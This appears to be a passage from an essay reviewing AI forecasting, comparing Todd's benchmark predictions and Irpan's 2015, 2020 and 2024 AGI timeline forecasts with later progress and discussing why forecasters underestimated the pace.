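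Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, although they were more bullish than most. Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

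Todd gives two main reasons for having been too cautious. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expected another 2 points each time would fall further behind.

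This record shows that being sceptical of announcements doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. It doesn't show that forecasters will always be too slow, because it covers only 18 months and many of the forecasts missed for the same reason. The forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Doubts about one mechanism are especially easy to extend too far. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how this happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer reasoning. Computing capacity could not grow fast enough to repeat that gain, so analysts began to expect slower progress in general. But longer reasoning was only one of four drivers of progress that Todd had identified in early 2025, and all four continued to bring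 gains. The others were larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, and software that lets models act as agents.

Ruling out one route to rapid progress may only slightly lower the chance of reaching it. If four independent routes each have a 30% chance of producing rapid progress, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Ruling out one of them lowers it to 66%. Real routes are less independent, since they all depend on computing power, so a doubt about computing power would matter much more than a doubt about transfer between games.

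Someone can doubt that models have a particular ability and still expect fast progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away earlier in the year, but now seemed likely by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argued that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The 2030 forecast may be wrong, but the weakness in learning alone does not show that it is.

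### Irpan's forecasts from 2015 to 2024

Irpan kept these questions separate. The 2018 post lists many failures of deep reinforcement learning and cites the progressive networks paper for the point that transfer between Atari games was possible but not guaranteed. Irpan found it hard to predict whether one task would help with another, except in obvious cases. Yet Irpan called transfer learning "absolutely the future", provided that agents first learned to solve individual tasks reliably, and was pessimistic about the short term but even more optimistic about the long term.

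Two years after Irpan's critique, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised and could now train agents that generalised to "new and previously unseen domains". Later tests on held-out tasks and new games show that the claim about generalisation was too broad, since success depended heavily on how closely the new tasks resembled the training tasks.

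In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (August 2020) forecast when AGI would arrive, defining AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all economically valuable work. The post also gave Irpan's 2015 forecast, and Irpan (2024) updated the 2020 forecast. The table shows the year by which Irpan expected AGI with each probability.

| Probability of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2024 |
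|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | Not given | Not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

In 2020, Irpan shortened the forecast for AGI despite writing that transfer learning had been "slower than expected". Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than expected, research tools were better, and larger models seemed to bring more of the gains. The language model GPT-3 had turned out better than Irpan expected. To take invented figures, if disappointing transfer multiplied the odds of early AGI by 0.7 and the other evidence multiplied them by 2, the odds would still rise by 40%.

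The surprises also made Irpan less certain. The 2015 forecast put 25 years between the 10% and 90% dates, and the 2020 forecast put 35. Readers can't recalculate the exact dates, which were a "gut feeling", but they can see which evidence moved the forecast and in which direction.

To test the case for slow progress, Irpan used an exercise called "trying hard to say no". The exercise is to assume that AGI is possible soon, work out the most plausible way it could happen, and then judge how believable that story is. In 2020, Irpan's story involved a popular product whose revenue would pay for ever larger models, which Irpan thought unlikely but worth taking seriously. By 2024, after the success of ChatGPT, Irpan wrote that everything in the story that had seemed unlikely had come true.

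Irpan also admits a mistake in the 2024 post. In 2020, Irpan had expected it to be very hard to make a model like GPT-3 act as if it had intentions, but fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses was enough to make it follow instructions. Irpan had correctly expected scale to matter but had overestimated how many new ideas it would take to use it.

By then, Irpan remembered early transfer papers as training on about five tasks and showing faster learning on a sixth. Large pretrained models could already do many tasks without specific training, and Irpan believed that methods such as PCGrad were no longer used and little studied. That judgement may have been premature, since Cai and colleagues adapted PCGrad for language models two years later.
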